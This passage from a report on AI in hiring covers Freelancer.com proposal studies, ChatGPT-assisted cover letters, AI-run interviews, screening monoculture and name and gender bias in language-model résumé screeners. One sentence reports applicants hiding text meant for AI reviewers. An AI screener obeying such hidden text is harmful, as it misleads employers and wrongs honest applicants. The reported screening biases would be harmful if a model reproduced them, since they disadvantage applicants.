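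To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, compare proposals with the job post and answer nine questions about each, with 0, 1 or 2 points per question. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the goal. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double:

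score = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

Scores therefore run from 0 to 18. A proposal got no tailoring points if it was more than 96% the same as another by the same freelancer. On a sample, Llama's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other. The study used Llama only to score proposals, and it had no part in the hiring.

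Galdin and Silbert then estimated how strongly the score and the price each influenced employers' choices, which lets them express tailoring in dollars:

value of a stronger signal = standard deviation of scores × (effect of one point ÷ effect of one dollar)

Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher helped a freelancer as much as a price cut of $25.67. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the figure was $14.85. The value of a single point fell by a larger proportion, from about $9 to about $3, but scores had also become more spread out, so proposals hadn't become more alike, at least on this measure. Employers could still see which proposals fitted the job, but they gave this less weight.

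Employers had some reason to care less about written proposals. Before ChatGPT, proposals that freelancers spent longer on got higher scores, even among proposals by the same person. Freelancers who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average proposal took less than a minute and a half. But, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers get around 60 applications within minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

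Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points in 2024, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took longer tended to score lower. The score no longer predicted a five-star rating, although the time spent on a proposal, which employers can't see, still did. The evidence on ratings is the weakest, because employers rate only the people they hire and the later sample has only 1,659 hires.

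### A simulated market without signals

A fall in the value of tailoring doesn't show that employers are hiring worse people. ChatGPT may also have changed how productive freelancers are and which jobs employers post. To isolate the effect of losing tailoring as a signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT.

In the model, each freelancer has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Effort is easier for able freelancers, and more of it usually produces a better proposal. Employers see the price, the proposal and visible details such as country and reputation, and pick whoever offers the best expected value. After fitting the model to the earlier data, the researchers removed all information about ability from the proposals. Freelancers could then compete only on price, and employers had to guess ability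 from the visible details.

In this simulated market, employers hire freelancers from the most able fifth 19% less often and those from the least able fifth 14% more often. These are relative changes, so a group that used to win 30 of every 100 jobs would win about 24 after a 19% fall. Visible details explain only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability, so they give employers little information about it. Able freelancers also tend to have somewhat higher costs, so they struggle to compete on price.

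The average winning price falls by 5%, from $108.02 to $102.68. This roughly makes up for the weaker hires, and employers end up less than 1% better off. Freelancers as a group lose 4%.

Nobody tested these freelancers' ability. Galdin and Silbert infer it from the prices and effort the freelancers chose, assuming that able people find effort easier. But someone with few other offers may also put in more effort because they give up less by doing so, and the model would count that person as able. Benzell raises a similar problem with cover letters in general, since poorer people give up less by spending time on them. The simulation also goes further than the real market had by 2024, when employers still put some value on tailoring.

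### What happened when the AI tool arrived

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the same tool as it happened. Their data covered 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. On 19 April, the platform launched the tool without warning for every freelancer with a Plus membership or higher. Freelancers with cheaper or free memberships didn't get it, and employers couldn't see who had it.

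This allows a comparison known as difference-in-differences:

effect of access = (change among freelancers with the tool) − (change among freelancers without it)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally. It is valid only if the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. That isn't certain, because those with access were far more active (about 19 bids per active week, compared with 2). OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the researchers had to assume that its effect had already settled.

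One study measured tailoring by how many words a letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to rarer words, on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to an AI writing tool raised the average score from 0.109 by about 0.02, or 19%, but that average includes many letters that freelancers wrote without the tool. Using it raised the score by about 0.18. The freelancers who had previously tailored their letters least gained the most, which makes letters less useful for telling applicants apart.

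Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (the employer opening a private chat) by 5.2%. But this result disappears if the parallel-change assumption is slightly wrong, so it is only weak evidence that the tool helped.

The study's most striking figures come from a simpler comparison of all bids before and after the launch. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between a freelancer's reputation score and callbacks rose by 22%. A link here is the increase in the chance of a callback that goes with a higher score when the other measured features stay the same. Because this comparison has no control group, the release of GPT-4 and other events of 2023 may account for part of both changes.

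The timing and pattern of the decline make the tool a plausible cause. The link with tailoring weakened in the first month after the launch. It fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the platform in the months before the launch and by 28% among the rest, perhaps because experienced employers noticed the change more easily. It also fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without it may have come from ChatGPT, but freelancers who tailored their letters by hand probably lost some of the benefit too.

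The stronger link with reputation is harder to interpret. The platform lists bids by reputation, so employers may have valued reputation more or may have stopped reading as far down the list. The link also grew stronger only for callbacks, not for final offers.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. Freelancers' asking prices and the winning prices didn't change noticeably either.

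### Why the simulation and the real market differ

| | Simulation | Observed launch |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the signal | Complete | Link with callbacks fell by about half |
| Use of AI | Writing is free for everyone | The tool wrote 17% of bids |
| Share of jobs filled | Falls from 40.86% to 40.23% | No detected change |
| Winning price | Falls by 5% | No detected change |
| Ability of the people hired | Falls | Not measured |
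| Time to adjust | Unlimited | Five months |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The number of jobs employers fill hardly changes in the simulation, and a drop of 0.6 percentage points would be hard to see in a chart of weekly hiring. The larger change is in who gets the jobs, which Cui and colleagues could not test because they had no measure of ability. Steady completion rates are mildly reassuring, but they don't measure how well freelancers did the work.

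The main disagreement is about prices. The simulated 5% fall did not appear, perhaps because the signal was only partly gone or because freelancers needed more than five months to change how they bid. In Galdin and Silbert's longer data, the average winning price was 4.6% lower after ChatGPT's release than before. This is close to the simulated figure, but so much else changed over those years that the match could be a coincidence.

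The studies also differ on how well reputation can replace a good letter. Cui and colleagues suggest that work histories partly made up for the lost information. In Galdin and Silbert's model, employers can also use reputation, but they learn very little about ability from it or the other visible details. Neither study settles this. Even if reputation is a good substitute on Freelancer.com, a graduate applying for a first job has no reviews from past employers.

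### When AI makes ability easier to see

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) presents a model in which AI can make applications more or less informative, depending on whether it helps experts or non-experts more. Suppose an expert's letter would score 8 points without AI and a non-expert's would score 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 4 to the non-expert's, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the non-expert's, the gap grows to 6.

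The model treats the quality of a letter as the sum of effort, expertise, a boost from AI and random noise. Let E, B and N be the variances of expertise, the boost and the noise, and let C be the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive when experts gain more. Effort is the same for everyone in the model, so the share of the variation in expertise that an employer can infer from letters is

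share = (E + C)² / [E × (E + B + 2C + N)]

Without AI, B and C are zero, so the share is 1/2 if E and N are both 1. If AI then adds a boost with a variance of 2 that is unrelated to expertise (B = 2, C = 0), the share falls to 1/4, because differences in how well people use AI act as extra noise. With B still at 2, the share returns to 1/2 only when C reaches about 0.62, and it is 2/3 when C is 1. So experts have to gain considerably more than non-experts before employers learn more than they did without AI. In theory, employers could also learn more if AI made experts' letters much worse, but the researchers consider this unlikely.

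They tested the idea in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators from Prolific. About half took part in a hiring experiment and the other half in a similar one with start-up pitches. Each writer in the hiring experiment had experience in either data science or management consulting but applied for jobs in both, first without ChatGPT and then with the option to revise with it. Evaluators knew whether the writer had access to ChatGPT and estimated the chance that the writer had experience in the field.

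ChatGPT made the pitches look slightly better and more alike, and Cowgill and colleagues estimate that it increased screening errors by 4% to 9%, using measures on a logarithmic scale. The plain average of the squared errors rose only from about 0.30 to 0.31, which could be due to chance. Answering "50%" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, which is better than the evaluators did with or without ChatGPT. Their answers contained some information about who was an expert, but the evaluators were too confident, and their accuracy was already so low without ChatGPT that it could not fall much.

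The covariance was slightly negative overall (−0.012), but it was positive (0.056) for writers from countries where English isn't the main language. Some evidence suggests that evaluators judged these writers more accurately when the writers had ChatGPT. One possible reason is that experts know their field's English vocabulary and can direct and correct a chatbot, whereas non-experts with limited English can't. In the podcast interview, Cowgill also suggests that AI is more likely to reveal talent in tasks with no obvious maximum score. Many people can write a nearly perfect short letter with help, which leaves experts little room to do better.

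Fradkin objects that no real data science expert would take part for about $12 an hour, and regards the experiment as a proof of concept. Cowgill replies that the theory only requires some people to know more than others. Such a difference is enough to show that AI can increase or reduce an employer's mistakes, but not to predict how many more a real employer will make.

### Better letters, but no more interviews

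*Labor Market Signals* (2026), which the *Journal of Labor Economics* has accepted, reports an experiment by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues in which professional recruiters judged cover letters. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote the letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. One group could use ChatGPT and received a short guide to writing prompts, while the other couldn't use it. Two recruiters from each company graded the applications without knowing about the two groups.

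ChatGPT raised the quality of the letters by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained most. But the recruiters were no more likely to say they would interview the students who had used it. The improvement was mostly in standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion, whereas the recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation section, but it didn't get significantly better. Clarity didn't improve either, apparently because ChatGPT's longer words offset a 39% drop in grammatical mistakes.

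A specific, personal reason for wanting the job may therefore still be informative. But 137 students are too few to rule out a modest effect on interviews, and they used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. A newer chatbot that interviewed the student first might write a much more convincing account of their motivation.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters evaluated some of the same letters. When they knew which applicants had used AI, they rated the best letters written without it more highly and were more likely to invite the applicants who wrote them. They couldn't identify AI-assisted letters any better than chance, so an applicant who writes an excellent letter without AI gets this advantage only if the employer has some other way of knowing who used it.

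Employers may still respond to careful editing. Cui and colleagues found that freelancers on Freelancer.com submitted more than three quarters of the AI tool's drafts within a minute. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer than usual, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average chance was 0.44%. The extra time may not be the cause, though, since freelancers probably spend longer on jobs that suit them.

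### When writing help increases hiring

An earlier kind of writing software pointed out errors in résumés and suggested corrections, but didn't write the text. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour platform, a random group of whom were offered this software. Employers hired more of the people who received the offer, and the weakest writers' résumés improved most.

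Employers were no less satisfied with their hires when applicants had this help, although Cowgill considers the evidence too imprecise to rule out a decline in quality. If good writing were mainly a signal of ability, the help should have led employers to hire people they later regretted. More likely, correcting mistakes made it easier for employers to see what applicants could do.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues note several differences between the platform experiment and their own. The platform's résumés were about 70 words long and mostly came from people outside English-speaking countries. Résumés written without help had a spelling and grammar error rate of 8%, compared with 2.8% in the Dutch students' letters, so there was more to correct. The platform experiment also took place in 2021, when employers had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had written a good résumé.

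In Galdin and Silbert's data, employers on Freelancer.com put a high value on tailored applications before ChatGPT, but the value they put on general qualities such as clear English was too small to distinguish from zero. If tailoring was the real signal, a chatbot that tailors every letter would weaken it, but software that only corrects grammar would not.

### Would a model screener also discount tailoring?

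The employers in both Freelancer.com studies were people, so these results don't measure how model screeners behave. People began to discount tailored letters within a month of the AI tool's launch. A model screener won't necessarily do the same, because it keeps scoring letters according to its training and instructions until someone changes them. All nine screeners that Pagan and colleagues tested gave higher scores to letters that resembled the job advertisement.

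In Galdin and Silbert's study, Llama didn't choose anyone, but it scored proposals on nine questions much like a rubric that an employer might give a screener. It gave the AI tool's proposals more than twice the average score of proposals from before ChatGPT, at a time when higher scores no longer predicted a five-star job. An employer who shortlisted freelancers by those scores would have favoured people who used the tool, with no sign that they did better work.

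## How do applicants and employers react to each other?

Dartmouth's careers page calls AI in hiring "the new arms race". On this view, applicants use AI to send more and better-looking applications, employers filter harder, and applicants respond by using even more AI. There is good evidence for some of these steps, but little evidence that harder filtering makes applicants use more AI, which would have to happen for the escalation to continue.

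### Why everyone might adopt AI and nobody gain

Suppose ten equally qualified people apply for a job and the employer shortlists four. Five of them use AI, which makes them 40% more likely to get a place than the other five. (That is near the middle of the range in Xu and colleagues' simulated shortlists.) If p is the chance for someone without AI, the ten chances have to add up to four places:

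5p + 5 × 1.4p = 4

So p is 33%, and the AI users have a 47% chance. Once all ten use AI, everyone has a 40% chance, the same as when nobody used it.

Each applicant still has a reason to use AI. The first person to adopt it raises their chance from 40% to 54%, and the last raises theirs from 29% to 40%. *Strategic Ranking* (2021) analyses this kind of competition, in which an applicant's reward depends on their rank after everyone has made an effort.

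AI may still save applicants time or make their experience easier to find. The 40% advantage is also uncertain because it comes from screeners that were given only a short summary. In Abbas Nejad and colleagues' experiment, Dutch recruiters were no more likely to interview students who had used ChatGPT. But applicants who believe AI gives them an advantage will use it even if they are wrong.

### What happens when applicants know the rule

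Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*, in which people change the features that a decision rule measures. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents can respond by filling an attic with unread books, and the number of books then becomes a much weaker predictor of how well a child will do.

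In their model, an institution first publishes a rule f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each applicant. An applicant with features x can then present features y instead, at a cost c(x, y), and chooses y to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

An applicant whom the rule would reject gains 2 by being accepted, so they change their features only if doing so costs less than 2.

Employers can plan for applicants' use of chatbots. Suppose a screener passes scores of 7 or more, and a chatbot can easily add up to two points. People whose own writing would score 5 can now pass. Raising the pass mark to 9 restores the old standard, but people who would have scored 7 or 8 on their own now need a chatbot too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that stricter cut-offs of this kind benefit the institution at the expense of the people it judges.

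An employer could keep its rule secret instead. Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can learn the rule from its results. In hiring, the job advertisement already reveals much of what a screener looks for.

### Why gaming makes applications less informative

Raising the pass mark works well only if all applicants can raise their scores by about the same amount. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nothing depended on it, and their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can improve on that. In a job application, gaming ability could be skill with chatbots or willingness to exaggerate. As the stakes rise or gaming gets easier, what people do reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

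A related paper by the same economists, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), expresses this as

x = η + mβγ

Here x is what the employer sees, η is the natural action, and γ is gaming ability. β is the weight that the employer's score gives to x, and m is how strongly people in general respond to that weight. The more an employer relies on a letter, the more gaming the letter contains.

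In the paper's example, a decision-maker who ignores gaming sets β, the weight on the data, to 1. The weight that fits the behaviour it causes is only 0.7. The best weight is even lower, about 0.6, because giving the data less weight than they seem to deserve discourages gaming.

These numbers fit a simple case in which gaming ability is unrelated to the natural action. An employer who started with a weight of 1 and updated it after each round of hiring would use roughly 0.53, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.74, and gradually approach 0.7. With much stronger gaming, the weight would keep swinging between high and low values. With a weight of 1, the average squared error would be 87% of what it would be if the employer ignored the letter. It would be 30% with a weight of 0.7 and 27% with 0.6, so most of the benefit comes from allowing for gaming at all, and choosing 0.6 over 0.7 adds little.

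An employer who competes with many others has little reason to choose 0.6. Applicants write for the whole market, so one employer choosing 0.6 would barely reduce gaming and would lose useful information. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competing employers to choose 0.7. Their model also treats all gaming as useless to the decision-maker, but a rewrite that makes real experience easier to see can be useful.

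### More applications and harder filtering

Applicants compete on the number of applications they send as well as on quality. If everyone applies for twice as many jobs and employers hold the same number of interviews, each application is half as likely to lead to an interview, which gives people a reason to send even more. Greenhouse's chief executive says that only three in 100 applications reach an interview, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). If each application had an independent 3% chance, a job seeker would need to send 23 for an even chance of at least one interview and 76 for a 90% chance.

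It is less certain that individuals are sending more applications. About half of the US job seekers Greenhouse surveyed in 2025 said they were, but the rise in applications per vacancy is partly due to a shortage of jobs.

Employers have become suspicious of applications. In November 2026, Greenhouse published a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. As Human Resources Director reports, 90% believed they had turned away real candidates because an application seemed fake or AI-generated, and 34% said they often did so. These figures are a better measure of employers' trust than of their mistakes, because employers seldom learn whether a candidate they rejected was genuine. Greenhouse also promotes its own AI interviews as the remedy, so it benefits if employers conclude that résumés no longer work.

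Kitson (2026), in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, reports on a survey of 500 people in the UK and Ireland, in which 55% of employers had seen applicants claim skills they didn't have and 25% had seen hidden text meant for AI reviewers. An employer needs to see only one case to answer yes, so the 25% figure could be true even if only about 1% of résumés contained hidden text.

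### Can employers detect AI writing?

In a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, 79% of more than 1,500 hiring managers said they could detect AI use in applications (cited in Wilson, 2026, *AI-assisted job applications move hiring's real test to the interview*). But the recruiters in Abbas Nejad and colleagues' second experiment did no better than chance.

Detection software can mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI output. Some detectors treat predictable text, which has low perplexity, as a sign of AI, and these writers often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of them as AI-generated, but they were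 rarely wrong about essays by American schoolchildren. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share classed as AI-generated fell to about 12%. Detectors have changed since 2023, and résumés differ from essays, so current error rates in hiring could be much higher or lower.

An employer learns little about applicants' ability from an AI detector, even an accurate one. Suppose 125 of 250 applicants used AI, and a detector flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags about 115 people, nearly all correctly. An employer who rejects them all loses almost half the pool without any evidence that those applicants would do the job worse.

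Cawley (2026) reports in *Neither side thinks hiring is working* that some young job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI.

### Can AI-run interviews replace the lost information?

In the Greenhouse survey, 57% of recruiters had added another human interview because of AI-driven applications. An interview lets an employer test the claims on a résumé. Katie Dolgin, a recruiter whom Wilson interviewed, asks applicants with an impressive result, "What did you try first that didn't work?" But a 20-minute interview with each of 254 applicants would take about 85 hours, so employers who want to speak to everyone are turning to AI interviewers. Of those surveyed, 52% said they already use them.

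*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment on such interviews. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, and randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same question guide as the recruiters. Human recruiters then reviewed each applicant's interview and test of language and analytical skills, and made the hiring decisions.

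Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. This is a 12% increase, or about one extra offer per 100 applicants. The share who started the job and stayed at least a month rose by 17%. In the revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The company's recruiters hadn't expected this. About 60% had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

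The AI covered slightly more of the required topics, which may have given recruiters more information. But about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person.

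The company made an offer to anyone who met its standard, so better interviews could lead to more offers. An employer with only four vacancies would hire four people even if its interviews improved. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruiting, also cautions that the result comes from one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

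Everyone in that experiment had an interview, so it doesn't show whether an AI interview is better than relying on a résumé. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only a candidate's résumé and its automated score, while others also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the report then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

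The difference was about 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34. In a second experiment, with 34,493 applications for one junior engineering job, the difference was 20 points and the interval included zero. AI interviews probably helped recruiters choose, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and passing another interview doesn't show that someone will do the job well.

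The interviews exposed some false or exaggerated claims. About 21% of the candidates who completed an interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill on their résumé but showed no proficiency in it. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency.

### Who is willing to take an AI interview?

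Three quarters of the applicants whom Aka and colleagues invited never completed the 30 to 40 minute interview. For the employer, the interview restores some of the effort that chatbots removed from applying. Those who finished were more likely to report a new job on LinkedIn five months later, even if they had failed the interview (21%, compared with 16% of those who didn't finish). Aka and colleagues infer that finishing reflects motivation to find a job more than ability.

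Recorded interviews can also drive away the people an employer most wants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, ran an experiment with over 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the US. Some had to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present, some had a live online interview, and some had no interview. Compared with no interview, the recorded interview reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points, or 53%, and the live interview reduced it by 17 points. The recorded interview put off many of the most qualified applicants, and women more than men. A separate survey experiment suggested that people saw recorded interviews as less fair and expected more competition.

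Able people may have other offers and less patience for a recorded interview. If so, requiring one tends to screen them out, and completing it isn't a sign of ability. A two-way AI interview may deter fewer people than a recorded one, but it still deters many, as the dropout rate in Aka and colleagues' study shows.

Job seekers' stated views on AI interviews are a poor guide to how they act. Kitson reports that only 8% of job seekers in the UK and Ireland told Greenhouse they would refuse one outright. In a larger Greenhouse survey of 2,832 job seekers, candidates accepted AI interviews only with human review and clear rules, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026).

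Dolgin also recommends work samples and tougher reference checks. A supervised work sample tests the ability that a letter only describes, but applicants can do a take-home task with the chatbot that wrote their letter. References and referrals draw on information that an applicant can't easily generate, but they favour people with the right contacts. Identity checks can expose invented candidates but can't assess a real candidate's ability.

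### Can the same people lose everywhere?

Employers who automate their screening may also start to choose the same applicants. Suppose each of 20 employers interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If the employers rank people independently, someone who applies to all 20 has a 0.75²⁰ chance of getting no interview, or about 0.3%. If all 20 use the same model and job description, the same quarter gets every interview and the other 75% get none. Researchers call this shared reliance on one system *algorithmic monoculture*.

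Using different language models only partly solves the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs by hand. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, and this tendency was stronger among the more accurate models. In a simulation where each of 20 employers picked one of the models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews.

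Some of those applicants may simply have been the weakest. All the simulated employers also used the same job description, whereas real applicants can look for jobs that suit them better.

The best field evidence comes from older screening software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants by how they played online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the researchers said that 10% of people who applied for four positions were recommended for rejection from all four.

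On average, the software rejected 41.8% of applications. If every application had that chance of rejection independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and 0.02% of people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. These figures are rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues' analysis also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Some employers also used exactly the same model, so anyone rejected by one was rejected by the others.

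Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, where the rejections looked as they would if each company had decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters invented those applications and gave them similar qualifications, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weakest. Real applicants' qualifications differ more, and human recruiters would probably reject some of the same people repeatedly too.

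*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether employers' use of a shared model would leave more people without work. Suppose two employers each hire one person and both rank Ana first, Ben second and Cem third. The first hires Ana and the second hires Ben, so Cem has no job. If the second employer had ranked Cem above Ben, Ben would have no job instead, and the number of people without work would be the same. This is a good reply to the claim that a shared model causes unemployment, but the model can still harm Cem if it wrongly ranks him last and every employer repeats the mistake.

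Shared screening could also increase the number of applications. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that applicants would each need to submit 25 applications for fewer than 0.1% of them to be rejected everywhere, compared with 10 if employers' decisions were independent.

### Is it really a spiral?

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves an applicant's chances | Laboratory tests of model screeners, with weaker and mixed results from human employers | Observed mainly in the laboratory |
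| People send more applications | Job seekers' own reports | Reported, but AI may not be the main cause |
| Employers give tailored letters less weight | Freelancer.com data from before and after ChatGPT | Observed in one market |
| Employers filter harder and add interviews | Greenhouse's surveys | Reported by a company that benefits |
| Harder filtering makes applicants use more AI | The incentives in the models above | Inferred |

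A researcher could test the last step by making screening stricter for a random group of vacancies, then counting how many applications people send and how many of those they write with AI. The job seekers Cawley describes are reacting partly in the opposite way, by trying to make their CVs sound less like AI.

Several things could stop a spiral. Applications already take little effort to write, so that effort can't fall much further. Employers can also give polished text less weight, as employers on Freelancer.com did, though a model screener won't do so by itself. Interviews and supervised tests limit mass applications by taking up applicants' time, but they risk losing good people who have other options. The job market also matters, since applications per graduate vacancy in Britain levelled off in 2026 even though AI tools kept improving.

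## Which applicants lose most?

Model screeners don't consistently disadvantage one sex or race. In an early study, models that match résumés to job descriptions mostly favoured White and male names, but most newer chat models either show no gap or slightly favour Black and female names. Applicants who disclose a disability or express doubts about AI usually do worse, and the evidence for this is more consistent. AI-written applications could narrow or widen the differences between groups. Researchers have measured some narrowing with human employers, but nobody seems to have measured any widening.

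### An early preference for White names

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports a correspondence experiment on three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar the texts are. Wilson and Caliskan added first names associated with Black or White men or women to 554 résumés, compared these with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% of résumés closest to each description.

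Each combination of model and occupation had its own test. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's names in every test. The 85.1% is a share of tests, not of shortlist places, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

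The result also depended on how common the names were. To reflect the US population, the main test used White names that appear in text about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names. With equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Part of the original preference for White names may therefore have been a preference for common names. White applicants do tend to have more common names, though, so they could still benefit.

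### Newer models often lean the other way

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 chat models on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. For each advertisement, they invented four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model decided separately whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. A similar test compared men with women. The table shows some of the results. Positive numbers mean that White or male candidates did better.

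| Model and release year | Invited in the race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

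The gap depends only on pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. GPT-3.5 invited only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of the 24,024 pairs.

None of the later models significantly favoured White or male names. Gao and colleagues think developers' training methods changed after 2023, first overcorrecting the old bias and then moving towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their evidence from before the change comes from a single model.

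In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) found a larger preference for women by making 22 models choose between two CVs. The CVs and job descriptions covered 70 professions. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's, and Rozado repeated each comparison with the names swapped. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women.

A model that ignored the names would pick the same CV before and after the swap, so the man and the woman would each win once. Women won 56.9% of the time and men 43.1%, which means that the woman won both times in about 14 more pairs per hundred than the man did. Position had a stronger effect, since the CV listed first won 63.5% of the time. When the models scored each CV separately, women's advantage was negligible.

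### Why do the studies disagree?

One reason is that developers train chat models in how to respond to people, including on sensitive subjects, whereas the embedding models' extra training was mostly for matching and sorting texts. An employer might use an embedding model to find the first hundred candidates and a chat model to rank them. Anyone the embedding model left out would then stay out, even if the chat model ranked the rest fairly.

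Forced choices also produce larger gaps than scores. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models résumés that differed only in a section on community activities and interests, which hinted at the candidate's ethnic background. When the models had to pick a winner, minority candidates seemed to succeed 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. Scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

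Chen and Xiao attribute the 0.39 to the order of the résumés and a preference for more complete ones. But an employer with ten interview slots has to break ties, and its software may do so by forced choice. Employers therefore need to test the method they use.

Scores aren't always so close. In a test by Roy and colleagues, the model Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 when it had names associated with Hispanic men and 85 when it had names associated with South Asian women. This is one of many combinations of model, job and name, so it probably overstates the typical gap.

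The same model can also favour women in one decision and men in another. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, which invited women slightly more often in Gao and colleagues' test, estimated $899 more for men in one version of the salary test.

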